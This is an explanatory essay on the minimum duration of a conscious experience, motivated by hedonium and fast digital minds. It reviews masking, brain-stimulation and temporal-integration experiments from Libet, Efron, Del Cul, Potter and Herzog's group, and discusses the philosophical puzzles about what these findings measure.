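# How long must a process run to produce a conscious experience?

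## What is being asked when we ask how brief an experience can be?

Philosophers of mind use "experience" to mean a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as a pain or the sight of red. Experiences that feel good or bad are usually called "valenced". Most people assume that any experience takes at least a little time, and psychologists and philosophers have argued for well over a century about how little is enough. The answer makes almost no practical difference for humans, whose brains all run at about the same speed, but it could make a very large difference for machines.

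Suppose an engineer works out which process in the brain amounts to a simple pleasure and runs a process with the same organisation on a chip. One complete run, a pleasure cycle, takes a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the next begins as soon as it ends. Does the chip feel anything? Someone who thinks that the organisation of a process fixes what it is like will lean towards yes, while someone who has read that the brain needs a few hundred milliseconds to make a stimulus conscious will probably lean towards no. The chip may feel nothing, but those few hundred milliseconds mostly measure the delay between a stimulus and the experience of it, not how long the experience lasts.

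Nobody has built such a chip, and nobody knows which process to copy. The idea comes from writing about the far future. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. People now use the word more loosely for matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible for its mass and energy. Shulman argued that if a civilisation spread across the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, all human and animal life on Earth would be negligible to utilitarians who add up pleasure and subtract pain.

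In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) describes how an AI that aims to maximise pleasure could save computation by running only the reward circuitry, without memory, perception or language. It could also simulate the circuitry coarsely, or replace repeated computations with a lookup table. Finishing each pleasure sooner would be another saving, because the hardware could then start the next one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make a related argument about whole minds. They point out that processor clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than people do, perhaps millions. They think a mind that lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year should be credited with the thousands of years.

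All of this assumes that a very short cycle is still a pleasure, and that pleasure comes in countable units. Knutsson (2017) replies to Shulman that it is quite unclear what one unit would be, or what hardware would have to do to produce one. Defining a unit would presumably include saying how long a state must last.

In the third century BC, the Abhidharma school of Buddhism held that perception is a series of separate moments of consciousness, as Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski recount in *Time Slices* (2016). They credit the word "moment" in Western science to the nineteenth-century naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer, who used it for the border between past and future, which need not have any length. Twentieth-century psychologists such as Stroud and Allport used the word in a rather different sense, for a packet of roughly 100 milliseconds, the "perceptual moment".

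### Five durations in one flash

When someone in a dark room sees a single one-millisecond flash of light, at least five lengths of time are involved, and "how long did that take?" could refer to any of them.

The stimulus lasts one millisecond. That is a fact about the lamp.

The latency is the delay between the stimulus and the experience it causes. During this delay, light triggers cells in the retina, signals travel up the optic nerve, and the visual areas process them. Estimates of the total differ by up to a factor of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* lists about 500 milliseconds from Benjamin Libet, who stimulated the brains of patients during surgery, and 50 to 80 from Susan Pockett for basic sensations. Christof Koch's estimate is around 250 for recognising an object as a particular kind of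 thing. The example assumes a latency of 300 milliseconds.

Some process within this activity constitutes the seeing, or directly underlies it. This process, called the realizer, has its own duration. On most views, the activity in the retina and optic nerve leads up to the seeing and is not part of it, but theories of consciousness disagree about where the realizer starts.

Measured by a clock, the experience of a one-millisecond flash lasts far longer than the flash. The encyclopedia's figure is 100 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the type of flash and how well the eye has adapted to the dark. To take illustrative but plausible numbers, if the experience starts 300 milliseconds after the flash begins and lasts 200 milliseconds, the lamp goes dark at 1 millisecond and the experience runs from 300 to 500 milliseconds.

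Yet the flash seems to the person to take no time. Felt duration is how long an experience seems to last to the person having it. Ernst Mach found that people experience stimuli of 40 milliseconds or less as "time points", with no noticeable duration. Felt duration gets a lot of attention in ethics because it seems natural that a pain that feels longer is worse for the person who has it. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues that this thought is hard to sustain once we ask what felt duration consists in.

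### Why a figure for one is not a figure for another

The flash shows that a short stimulus can cause a long experience, so it is a mistake to assume that the two last equally long. A more serious error in this area is to infer how long an experience lasts from its latency, the delay before it starts. If a person begins to see a lamp 300 milliseconds after it comes on, the experience could still last 200 milliseconds, 20 or 2.

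Herzog and colleagues say that the temporal resolution of vision and the duration of a percept are independent, and they criticise earlier researchers for conflating them. People judge two disks to be simultaneous if the disks appear within about 40 milliseconds of each other, and some took this as evidence that a perception lasts at least 40 milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues reply that it shows only that unconscious processing cannot separate the two disks, which seems right. But they later seem to confuse when a percept begins with how long it lasts. They discuss an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the visual cortex could still change how two brief figures merged up to 400 milliseconds after the figures appeared. They conclude that consciousness cannot have occurred before then, and that the result provides a lower bound for the minimal duration of percepts. If the inference about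 consciousness holds at all, the result limits how early the percept can begin. To get a minimum duration from it, one would have to count the preceding processing as part of the percept, and on their own model that processing is unconscious.

Felt duration is also a poor guide to clock duration. Herzog and colleagues propose that the brain codes a stimulus's duration as it codes colour, by attaching a label. A 50-millisecond green line gets the labels "green" and "50 ms", but the percept need not last 50 milliseconds, just as the neurons that code its colour need not be green. Lee makes a similar but more general argument in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*. Introspection suggests that experiences of extended events are themselves extended processes whose structure mirrors those events, but Lee argues that introspection may be wrong about this.

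*Temporal Consciousness* (2010), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, describes an opposing and intuitively appealing principle from Izchak Miller, that what we experience and our experiencing of it occupy the same interval. If Miller is right, careful reports of how long things seem to last carry information about how long the experiences last, whereas on the label account they carry little. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure brief experiences, because nearly everything we know about them comes from what people report. Even the 100 to 400 milliseconds for the flash could partly reflect labels. Herzog and colleagues accept this about their own model, writing that experiments can access the labels but cannot time the percept directly.

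### The realizer and the experience

The chip from the beginning needs no outside stimulus for the pleasure to start, so we can set aside the stimulus and the latency. Felt duration isn't relevant either, since the puzzle is whether the chip feels anything at all. The question of how brief an experience can be is therefore about the process on the chip and the experience, if any, that it realizes. Evidence about latency bears on this question only if some of the processing that seems merely to lead up to an experience turns out to be part of what makes it an experience.

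An experience and its realizer cannot differ in length if the Temporal Identity Principle is true. Builes and Impagnatiello discuss this principle, which they take from Lee, in *Experience and Time*. It holds that every experience occupies the same interval as its physical correlate. Physicalists who think that an experience is a brain process have to accept it, since a thing cannot last longer than itself. Those who hold the weaker view that experiences exist in virtue of brain processes do not strictly have to accept it, but it would be odd to reject it, since a party, for example, exists in virtue of what the guests are doing and lasts exactly as long as they keep doing it.

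Dualists, who take experiences to be something over and above the physical processes that produce them, can allow the two to differ in duration, while everyone else must hold that they last equally long. Chappell (2018), in *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration*, imagines that pleasure needs 100 milliseconds of the right neural activity to get going, in which case a second of such activity might produce a second of pleasure that starts and ends 100 milliseconds late. On a view like that, a very short process could conceivably produce a long experience.

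"The realizer" can also mean more or less of the brain. Builes and Impagnatiello distinguish the total correlate of an experience, the smallest set of physical events that guarantees it, from the core correlate, the part that makes it this experience and not some other one. For an experience of blue, the core might be certain activity in a colour area of the visual cortex, while the total would include whatever else has to happen for there to be any experience. An engineer who copies only the core of a pleasure onto the chip may get a very brief process that would be a pleasure inside a working brain but is nothing much by itself, and its duration would be the wrong one to ask about.

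### What a minimum would be a minimum of

Hearing a whole song is an experience that takes minutes, but people have it by having shorter experiences. A minimum duration is more interesting for basic experiences, which nobody has by having others. Builes and Impagnatiello use the name "Minimal Positive Duration" for the thesis that basic experiences have such a minimum. On this thesis, there is a fixed length L, greater than zero, such that whenever you are conscious at a time through a basic experience, that experience fills an interval of at least L that includes or borders that time.

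They later argue that the thesis is false, but its narrow scope matters more here. They state it only for human beings as they actually are, and say explicitly that it makes no claim about what other possible creatures might experience. The thesis could be true of everyone who has ever lived, with L at 100 milliseconds, and the microsecond chip might still feel something. To know whether the limit also applies to chips, we need to know why L has the value it has.

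L might be a physical-time threshold, a minimum number of seconds on any hardware, or a step threshold, a minimum number of processing operations that must happen one after another, at any speed. Experiments on ordinary human brains can't easily distinguish the two, because neurons work at a more or less fixed pace, so a given number of steps always takes about the same time. On faster hardware, the two thresholds would differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a basic experience takes 50 successive operations. A brain that takes 5 milliseconds per operation would need a quarter of a second, while a chip that takes 10 nanoseconds per operation would finish in half a microsecond.

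Tomasik (2011) opened an online discussion, *Sentience and clock speed*, with a passage from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about a sentient upload, a human mind running as software. If the upload runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, the outside world will appear to it to have slowed down a thousandfold. This description assumes that the upload still has experiences at the higher speed. Someone who thinks an experience must last some minimum number of seconds would not accept that without an argument. Shulman leans toward the same assumption when he measures the output of hedonium in "hedons per computation", where hedons are units of pleasure, because that measure leaves out clock time.

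The minimum length of an experience affects how much pleasure hedonium could produce. If every pleasure has to last 100 milliseconds by the clock, one process running pleasures back to back gets through ten in a second. If microsecond cycles count, it gets through a million. An engineer can shorten a cycle by running the same operations faster or by cutting operations out, as Bostrom's economising AI does with its lookup tables. A minimum measured in seconds would rule out very brief cycles of either type, whereas a minimum measured in steps would allow the faster cycle and rule out the stripped-down one only if too few operations remained.

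## What do masking and brain stimulation show about the processing time a percept needs?

Showing people shorter and shorter flashes until they stop seeing them does not reveal the briefest possible experience, because the eye adds up light over time. Adolphe-Moïse Bloch reported in 1885 that whether someone can see a short flash depends on its intensity multiplied by its duration. A 1-millisecond flash is as visible as a 50-millisecond flash at a fiftieth of the intensity, and the two look much alike. Bloch's law holds for flashes of up to roughly 100 milliseconds in the dark, and up to some shorter limit in bright surroundings. Beyond that limit, making a flash longer hardly makes it easier to see.

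The law sets no lower limit on a flash's duration. People can see a flash of any duration if it is bright enough, even an electric spark that lasts a few microseconds. The light-sensitive cells in the retina keep responding long after the spark has gone, so the brain never receives a signal as short as the spark. To measure how much time the brain needs, researchers therefore have to interfere with the processing after it has started.

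### How a mask interrupts processing

Backward masking does this with a second stimulus. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds at one of four places on a screen. People easily see such a flash if the screen then stays blank. In the experiment, a mask made of letters appeared around the same place after a short delay and stayed for 250 milliseconds. The time from the onset of the digit to the onset of the mask, called the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), ranged from 16 to 100 milliseconds. When the SOA was short enough, people reported seeing no digit.

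A later event can hide an earlier one because the brain has not finished processing the earlier one. Scalp electrodes first detected a response to the digit at the back of the brain about 85 milliseconds after it appeared, and the activity then spread forwards over roughly the next 100 milliseconds. The mask sets off a similar sequence, delayed by the SOA. In a region on the underside of the temporal lobe, the response to the digit stopped about 180 milliseconds after the mask appeared, so it lasted longer when the SOA was longer.

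The digit was on the screen for 16 milliseconds on every trial and only the delay before the mask varied, so the SOA limits processing and not just exposure. *Visual word recognition* reports an even starker contrast, from an experiment in which words appeared for only 17 milliseconds. When the mask left just enough time to process one word, readers could not process two. When the mask was delayed to 400 milliseconds, they categorised single words almost perfectly and got nearly 95% right with two at once. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* points out that the input is the same with or without a mask until the mask arrives. If the mask changes what people see, some of the processing behind their seeing must still have been unfinished at that point.

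The SOA is only a rough measure of processing time, though. If a mask switched off the digit's activity after a fixed delay, every extra 10 milliseconds of SOA would prolong that activity by 10 milliseconds. In the electrical signal that Del Cul and colleagues tracked, the activity lasted only about 5.5 milliseconds longer. Further forward in the temporal lobe, the activity dipped only slightly or continued, particularly at long SOAs.

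After each trial, people judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how visible it had been. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so they mostly either saw a digit or didn't. As the SOA rose from 33 to 66 milliseconds, they went from missing most of the digits to seeing most of them, with an average threshold of 43.9 milliseconds. With the SOA fixed at 50 milliseconds, close to the threshold, brain activity was the same for seen and unseen digits until about 270 milliseconds after the digit appeared. Then, on the trials where people saw the digit, activity surged across frontal, parietal and temporal areas and stayed higher until about 400 milliseconds.

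The experiment yields two figures, 44 and 270 milliseconds, but neither measures how long an experience lasts. The 270 milliseconds are a latency, and possibly just the latency of being able to report, since Del Cul and colleagues describe the surge as a correlate of "conscious reportability". The 44 milliseconds are how long before its mask a digit must appear to be seen. Once the experience begins, it might last a second or a hundredth of a second.

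### Faces, and pictures that last 13 milliseconds

In 1994, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovée measured how long face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys keep firing when a mask interrupts them. *The Neurophysiology of Backward Visual Masking*, by Rolls, Tovée and Panzeri, restates the result and calculates how much information the interrupted firing carries. A face shown for 16 milliseconds with no mask could keep the neurons firing for 200 to 300 milliseconds. When a mask began 20 milliseconds after the face did, they fired for only 20 to 30. On half the trials with that interval, humans who saw the same pictures on the same equipment could still tell which of six faces had appeared. With an interval of 40 milliseconds, they could do so on 97% of trials. Both figures are corrected for guessing.

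The short burst still carries some information, though less than the full response. At an SOA of 20 milliseconds, one neuron's firing gave on average 0.1 bits of information about which face had appeared, compared with 0.3 bits without a mask. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Each neuron gives only a little information, but many neurons respond to each face.

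If seeing a face consists in the firing of neurons like these, the people in the experiment may have had experiences that lasted about 30 milliseconds. But that is a large assumption, because the neurons may only pass information about the face to other areas, where a 30-millisecond burst could set off activity that lasts ten times as long. Naming the right face also doesn't prove that a person saw it. In Del Cul and colleagues' experiment, people compared the digit with 5 better than chance at SOAs of 50 and 66 milliseconds, even on trials where they said they had not seen it.

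In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) tested theories on which a stimulus becomes conscious only after higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. By the estimate they cite, that round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds, so people should fail to see a picture if another replaces it sooner. They showed streams of six or twelve colour photographs at 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds each, with no gaps, so that each photograph masked the one before. Participants had to say whether the stream had included a picture that fitted a description, such as "bear catching fish". Half read the description before the stream and half only afterwards.

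Both groups did better than chance at every speed, and their performance declined gradually, with no sharp drop below 50 milliseconds. In the six-picture version, people who correctly said yes then picked the right photograph out of two that fitted the description 73% of the time. People who had missed it picked correctly 52% of the time, close to chance. An earlier study, *The speed of sight* (2001), found that five people performed above chance at 14 milliseconds per image, but, as Potter and colleagues note, the experimenters had shown them the target picture in advance.

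Photographs may be poor masks, however. An expanse of sky has few edges, so it does little to disturb the same part of the previous picture. A replication published in 2016, with 16 people for each kind of mask, reproduced the original result with photographs as masks. With coloured squares between the pictures, people did no better than chance at 13 milliseconds, and with masks made only of coloured lines they did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds. At 53 milliseconds they beat chance with every mask. The original finding therefore held up, but the claim that 13 milliseconds of processing are enough did not, because the brain could probably still use a picture after the next one had replaced it. The results with line masks do not prove that more time is needed, since those masks might slow the first pass of signals through the visual system as well as cut it off.

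*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* also challenges the interpretation. It reports that early visual cortex became active again late in processing even in these very fast streams, so their speed may not block feedback at all. Either way, the dispute is about whether a picture needs 13 milliseconds or closer to 50 before the next one appears. It doesn't settle how long the experience of the bear lasted.

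### Libet's half second

Libet arrived at his 500-millisecond latency by stimulating the brain directly. He applied trains of weak electrical pulses to the area of the cortex that handles touch in awake patients, who felt a tingling in, for example, the hand. When the pulses were only just strong enough to work, the train had to last about half a second. A distinctly shorter train of the same strength produced no sensation at all, rather than a shorter or fainter tingle. Libet concluded that brain activity has to continue for about half a second before anyone feels anything.

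People can feel a single very brief pulse to the skin, so Libet needed a further argument to extend his finding about cortical stimulation to ordinary touch. He found that a train of pulses to the cortex could abolish the feeling of a skin pulse even if the train began 200 milliseconds or more after it. This is backward masking, with the cortical train as the mask. In a later experiment, patients with electrodes in the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, had to say in which of two intervals a train had occurred. They did better than chance with trains too short to feel, but a train had to last nearly 400 milliseconds longer before they reported even an uncertain sensation.

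Libet took this to mean that duration itself turns unconscious detection into conscious feeling. If he was right, the process that realizes an experience must itself run for half a second or more, at least in human brains. The half second would not be just a delay before that process starts, because activity of the same kind that stopped sooner would not realize any experience.

Pockett argued in 2002, using Libet's own early data, that most of the half second is the time an electrode needs to build up an adequate response in the cortex, and that the sensation follows only about 80 milliseconds later. Each pulse in a train makes the cortex respond more strongly to the next, an effect called facilitation. The first pulses of a weak train would therefore produce a response too small to feel, and the response would grow with each pulse until it was large enough. Facilitation would also explain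 Libet's finding that stronger pulses work with shorter trains.

It may also explain the thalamus result. A longer train produces a larger and longer response, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether size or duration makes the difference between detecting and feeling. Pockett's account seems better because a half-second requirement on ordinary touch is a strong claim to rest on trains of artificial pulses that the cortex never otherwise receives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she does allow that something near 500 milliseconds may be necessary for complicated judgements about what one feels. Her lower figure for simple sensations is close to that of the neurologist Robert Efron, who estimated in 1967 that simple sights and sounds need at least 60 to 70 milliseconds of neural processing.

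Reaction times don't decide between 80 and 500 milliseconds. People can respond to a touch in well under half a second, but Libet could reply that they respond first and feel the touch afterwards. According to the encyclopedia, people do sometimes react to a stimulus before it becomes conscious.

### Efron's minimum and visible persistence

Efron also tried to measure the length of percepts themselves. One way is to present a flash and have the observer adjust the timing of a brief signal, such as a tone, until it seems to coincide with the flash's disappearance. *The Minimum Duration of a Perception* (Efron, 1970) reported that stimuli lasting up to about 120 to 130 milliseconds all produce percepts of the same minimum length. Efron put this minimum between 120 and 240 milliseconds for vision and between 120 and 170 for hearing. Longer stimuli produced percepts that lengthened smoothly with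 the stimulus. A 10-millisecond flash and a 100-millisecond flash would thus produce experiences that last the same number of milliseconds.

This is the closest the older literature comes to directly measuring the shortest experience. But it can also be understood as a measure of visible persistence, the long-known effect in which a brief flash seems to stay in view for a moment after it has gone. *On the Relations among Different Measures of Visible and Informational Persistence* (Loftus and Irwin, 1998) lists Efron's method among the ways to measure this effect. It also discusses a 1980 review by Max Coltheart, who noted that longer stimuli leave shorter persistence.

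Suppose a flash sets off a response in the visual system that lasts about 130 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond flash will then seem to linger for 120 milliseconds after it ends, and a 100-millisecond flash for 30. The total is 130 in both cases, which is Efron's constant minimum. On this account, the minimum is due to the slowness of the visual system and has nothing to do with what a conscious state requires, so it would not apply to an experience that begins outside the senses.

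Long and Beaton (1980), in *The effects of spatial frequency and target type on perceived duration*, attribute visual persistence to the retina. They flashed patterns of stripes for 40 or 70 milliseconds and had five observers rate each flash as short, medium or long. Observers rated patterns with fine stripes as shorter than patterns with broad ones. Long and Beaton had predicted this because the fading image that a broad stripe leaves on the retina stays visible for longer. Other researchers place the persistence in the cortex. In either case, a minimum duration that changes with the width of the stripes looks more like a property of the input than of consciousness.

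The same observers also rated the 70-millisecond flashes as longer than the 40-millisecond ones. Both are well below Efron's critical duration, so on his account they should have produced equally long percepts. Bloch's law could reconcile the ratings with his account. A 70-millisecond flash delivers more light than a 40-millisecond one and may look stronger, and observers who could answer only "short", "medium" or "long" might well have called the stronger flash longer.

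Efron's method compares when the flash seems to end with when a tone seems to occur, but both are subject to delays that nobody has measured independently. If the brain takes longer to register the end of a flash than its beginning, the method will overestimate how long the percept lasts. The encyclopedia quotes the textbook authors Coren, Ward and Enns, who could say only that the minimum is probably between 25 and 150 milliseconds, depending on the task.

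People can go on extracting information from a picture after it has gone, so persistence is more than an appearance. According to *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation*, leaving a picture unmasked helps about as much as showing it for another 100 milliseconds. A mask removes that benefit. Efron's minimum of 120 milliseconds may therefore apply only to stimuli shown alone. In Potter's streams at 53 milliseconds per picture, percepts that long would have to overlap, so that people saw two or more photographs at any moment. If the percepts do not overlap, some visual experiences are shorter than Efron's minimum.

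### Never experienced, or experienced and forgotten?

Nearly every figure so far depends on what people report afterward. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne pointed out that such reports can be interpreted in two ways. In one of their examples, a disc is followed by a ring that fits closely around it, and at the right SOA people report the ring but deny that there was a disc. The brain may have removed the disc before it reached consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this explanation "Stalinesque", after show trials that present false evidence from the start. Or people may have seen the disc for an instant before the ring erased their memory of it, an explanation they call "Orwellian" because it involves rewriting history after the fact.

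Both stories fit Del Cul and colleagues' data. On the Stalinesque story, experience of the digit begins with the surge at about 270 milliseconds, and people never experience digits that fail to produce a full surge. On the Orwellian story, people experienced seen and unseen digits alike during the first 270 milliseconds, when brain activity did not distinguish them, and the surge marks only which digits they remember and report. Even unseen digits evoked more activity than the mask alone at almost every stage, including a small, short-lived version of the late surge.

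The minimum processing time for an experience depends on which story is true. If the Stalinesque story is true, the digit needs a head start of 44 milliseconds to be experienced. On the Orwellian story, it needs that head start to be remembered, and some experiences are briefer than any that people can report. The same doubt applies to Libet's skin pulses, because a later train of pulses to the cortex could have erased the memory of a feeling that had already occurred.

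Dennett and Kinsbourne reject the choice. They argue that the person cannot tell the two stories apart from the inside, that no behaviour or brain recording could do so from the outside, and that the brain has no finishing line that a content must cross to become conscious. They conclude that, over a few hundred milliseconds, there is no fact about which story is true. They do not claim this for longer periods, where having an experience and then forgetting it clearly differs from never having had it.

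An obvious reply is that a fact may exist even if nobody can find it out. Suppose a patient felt pain during surgery and a drug then erased every memory of it. Most people would say the patient suffered, and it is not clear why that would change if the pain lasted a tenth of a second and was forgotten at once. Dennett and Kinsbourne would answer that at this scale the pain and the forgetting are not separate events, and that there is only a single process that never had any of the effects by which we recognise pain. That is plausible only if those effects are part of what makes something a pain, which many philosophers deny.

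In 2013, Claire Sergent and colleagues briefly showed people a faint striped patch on one side of a screen, without a mask, at a contrast where people often miss it. A cue then drew attention to that side or the other, and afterwards people reported the direction of the stripes and how visible the patch had been. When the cue was on the same side as the patch, people judged the direction better and rated the patch as more visible, even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch. The cue carried no information about the stripes. Sergent and colleagues concluded that attention can trigger conscious perception of a stimulus that has already gone and that people would otherwise have missed.

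This goes against the idea that the first 100 or 200 milliseconds of visual activity always determine whether someone will report seeing a stimulus. The Orwellian can still say that people faintly experienced every patch and that the cue kept some of these experiences from being forgotten. The visibility ratings cannot rule this out, because people made them later, from memory. But the Orwellian has to assume more here than with a masked digit. On the uncued trials, nothing followed the patch that would obviously erase it, so the Orwellian has to say that people forgot it within about a second, even though their task was to look for it.

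People shown a dozen letters for an instant can name only a few, but they can name whichever row a later cue picks out, and they typically insist that they saw all the letters. Their reports support the view that they saw the letters and then forgot them. Sergent's participants, by contrast, gave low ratings to the patches they missed, which makes her reading somewhat more likely.

If she is right, the same patch could become conscious soon after it appeared or several hundred milliseconds later, depending on when attention reached it. Some of the delay would be time spent waiting for attention, so latency would be even less like a fixed amount of processing than the range from Pockett's 80 milliseconds to Libet's 500 suggests.

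## Does the brain deliver experience in separate moments, and how long are they?

If experience arrives in separate packets, as Stroud thought, the shortest possible experience is plausibly one packet long. Psychologists have often tried to measure that length by testing how close together two events must be before people perceive them as one. The result depends heavily on which events they use.

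People can hear two clicks as separate when they are as little as 1 to 3 milliseconds apart, according to figures that Herzog and colleagues collect. Two taps on the skin have to be about 10 milliseconds apart, and two flashes about 25. These tests measure whether a single sensory channel preserves a trace of the gap. Part of the difference comes from the sense organs, since the ear and the skin turn movement into nerve signals mechanically, while the eye relies on a slower chemical reaction. In a long train of flashes, people stop seeing flicker once the gaps shrink to about 16 milliseconds, or roughly 60 flashes a second, though some birds and insects still see it at faster rates. Judging which of two events came first is a different task, because the brain has to compare signals from two channels. The events must be 20 to 50 milliseconds apart, whether they are both sights, both sounds,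 or one of each.

None of these figures can be the length of a snapshot. People can see motion between two neighbouring stimuli that appear 3 milliseconds apart. If vision took one snapshot every 40 milliseconds, both stimuli would usually fall inside a single snapshot and the motion would be lost. If it took one every 3 milliseconds, people could see the motion, but two disks shown 40 milliseconds apart should look successive, and they often look simultaneous.

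Estimates of how long the brain keeps combining separate pieces into one thing vary even more. The psychologist Peter White gives examples in a letter to *Inference* (2022). People can read a word whose letters appear at different times if all the letters arrive within about 80 milliseconds. Three pictures in a rapid stream, each showing one corner of a square, can merge into a broken square across 240 milliseconds. People can also name a letter better than chance when its dots are split between two displays, neither readable alone, that appear up to 500 milliseconds apart. The longest integration time White knows of, for patterns of motion, is about 3 seconds, and he doubts that anyone would take it for the length of a conscious moment. It's hard to see why any of the shorter spans would be a better measure of one.

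### Two lines that people see as one

When a green disk immediately replaces a red one, people see a single yellow disk. Psychologists call this feature fusion. In 2009 Frank Scharnowski and colleagues studied it with verniers, pairs of short vertical lines, one above the other, with the lower line shifted slightly to the left or right. They showed a vernier for 30 milliseconds, then one with the opposite shift in the same place for another 30. People saw one vernier, with a shift between the two.

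Scharnowski and colleagues adjusted the shifts until each vernier dominated about half the time, and then applied a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex at various delays. White reports that pulses 45 to 120 milliseconds after the display began favoured the later vernier, while pulses at 145 to 370 milliseconds favoured the earlier one. So the brain must have kept some information about each vernier for at least 370 milliseconds, about six times the length of the display, although nobody could report seeing either one separately.

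Herzog and colleagues take their figure of 400 milliseconds from this experiment. But it can't show whether experience comes in separate moments, because a window that slides along continuously, always blending the last few hundred milliseconds, would merge the two verniers just as well.

### The moving-line experiments

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found a way to tell separate windows from a sliding one. They flashed a vertical line in the centre of a screen for 20 milliseconds. Pairs of lines followed, one line on each side, with each pair appearing 40 milliseconds after the last and further out. Observers saw two streams of lines moving apart but didn't see the central line, because the next lines masked it.

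If the central line was a vernier, however, its shift seemed to belong to the whole stream, although every other line was straight. If one later line had the opposite shift, the two cancelled and observers could only guess the direction. Even when the experimenters explained this and asked only for the direction of the central shift, all ten observers failed if the opposite shift came 290 milliseconds after the central line, and about half failed at 450 milliseconds.

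The next experiment used shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. When a left shift at 0 was followed by a right shift at 330, observers were at chance. When the right shift came at 490 instead, they reported it about 73% of the time, roughly as often as they reported a single shift. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues then combined all three, with left at 0, right at 330 and left at 490. Observers who tried to report the central shift were still near chance, so the shifts at 0 and 330 had cancelled. Observers who tried to report the later shift could report the one at 490.

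A sliding window of fixed length cannot produce this result. It would have to be at least 330 milliseconds long to merge the shifts at 0 and 330, but then it should also merge the shifts at 330 and 490, which are only 160 milliseconds apart and closer together on the screen. A border seems to fall somewhere between 330 and 490 milliseconds, so that shifts merge only with others on the same side.

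The border seems to depend on when the stream starts. In another version, the central line was straight and the only shifts were two in opposite directions, at 330 and 490 milliseconds. Observers could report each one, but the two should have cancelled if the window had opened at the first shift. In a longer stream, with three shifts before the 450-millisecond mark and three after it, the shifts merged within each group.

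This is good evidence that something in vision works in separate windows, though the border between windows is less sharp than the theory suggests. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues excluded two of the eleven observers from the three-shift experiment because these two didn't merge shifts at 0 and 330 ms. That seems fair, since the test makes no sense for them, but it means the border falls in different places for different people. The shift at 490 ms also seemed to slightly affect judgements of the central line.

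It's less clear that these are windows of consciousness. White thinks the visual system is working out that a series of separate lines is one moving object, much as it does with a ball that passes behind railings, and that this takes around 370 milliseconds on average. Merging stays within one stream, which fits his account. If each object has its own window, two objects that appear at different times should have windows that start and end at different times, and experience would never refresh all at once. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues leave open how windows start in ordinary vision, where there is usually no blank screen and no clear beginning.

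### A long wait for a possibly short percept

Herzog's group explains all this with a two-stage model. *All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020) defends the model using cases where a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. In the colour phi illusion, for example, a disk flashes in one place, then a disk of another colour flashes nearby, and people see a single disk that moves across and changes colour halfway. The brain has no information about the new colour until the second disk appears, so the percept of a change halfway must form afterwards.

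In this model, unconscious processing runs continuously and tracks timing to within a few milliseconds. When it finishes, a percept appears with all its features at once, including motion and duration as labels. Herzog and colleagues compare this to being asked about a holiday and answering that it was three days in Tuscany and four in Venice. The answer describes a week but takes much less time to give. The model therefore allows for both a 3-millisecond sensitivity to motion and a 400-millisecond wait for the percept.

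They suggest that processing finishes when a network of neurons settles into a stable state, called an attractor, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The network would take longer to settle on harder problems, so percepts wouldn't arrive at regular intervals.

The model leaves open how long a percept lasts once it appears. It might stay until the next one replaces it, just as a digital watch shows the same minute while the quartz inside keeps oscillating. Or it might last only a moment, with no experience until the next percept. Herzog and colleagues illustrate their model with the momentary version but think experiments cannot determine which is right.

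A long integration window doesn't show that any experience is long, because on the two-stage model the window is part of the delay before the experience begins. If each percept lasted 10 milliseconds and a new one came every 400 milliseconds, a person would be conscious for 2.5% of waking life. That would matter to anyone who measures pleasure by how long it lasts. The person wouldn't notice the gaps, because no percept would represent them.

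I don't think the data give us any reason to prefer the momentary version, though. The moving-line results are evidence of jumps in what people experience, but as Mogensen points out, jumps in content don't prove gaps in consciousness. The pictures in a slide show change abruptly, but the screen need not go dark between them. One option Herzog and colleagues consider is that the settled state of the network is itself the experience. That would limit how brief a percept could be, because a network has to hold a pattern for some time before it makes sense to call the pattern stable. Another is that settling triggers a further signal that makes the content conscious, in which case the percept could be as long or as short as the signal.

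### What sets the length of the window

In *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) used the moving lines to study what ends a window. Standard models of decision-making predict that the brain stops gathering evidence once it has enough. To test this, the researchers split the central shift into three smaller ones spread over the first quarter of a second. The evidence came in later, but the window didn't get longer.

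Merging did continue for longer when the visual system had more to process. In another experiment, with eleven participants, they gave it more to process by adding two opposite shifts in neighbouring lines early in the stream, which cancelled each other and so left the total unchanged. Even in the easy version, windows in this kind of display seem to last at least about 350 milliseconds.

A third experiment cut the blank between successive lines from about 21 milliseconds to 4, which fit more lines into the same time. The length of the window depended on elapsed time, not on the number of lines. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the load result, because extra straight lines also give the brain more to process. It also doesn't show that the brain needs a fixed amount of time however fast it runs, since the number of lines on a screen is not the number of operations the brain performs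 on them.

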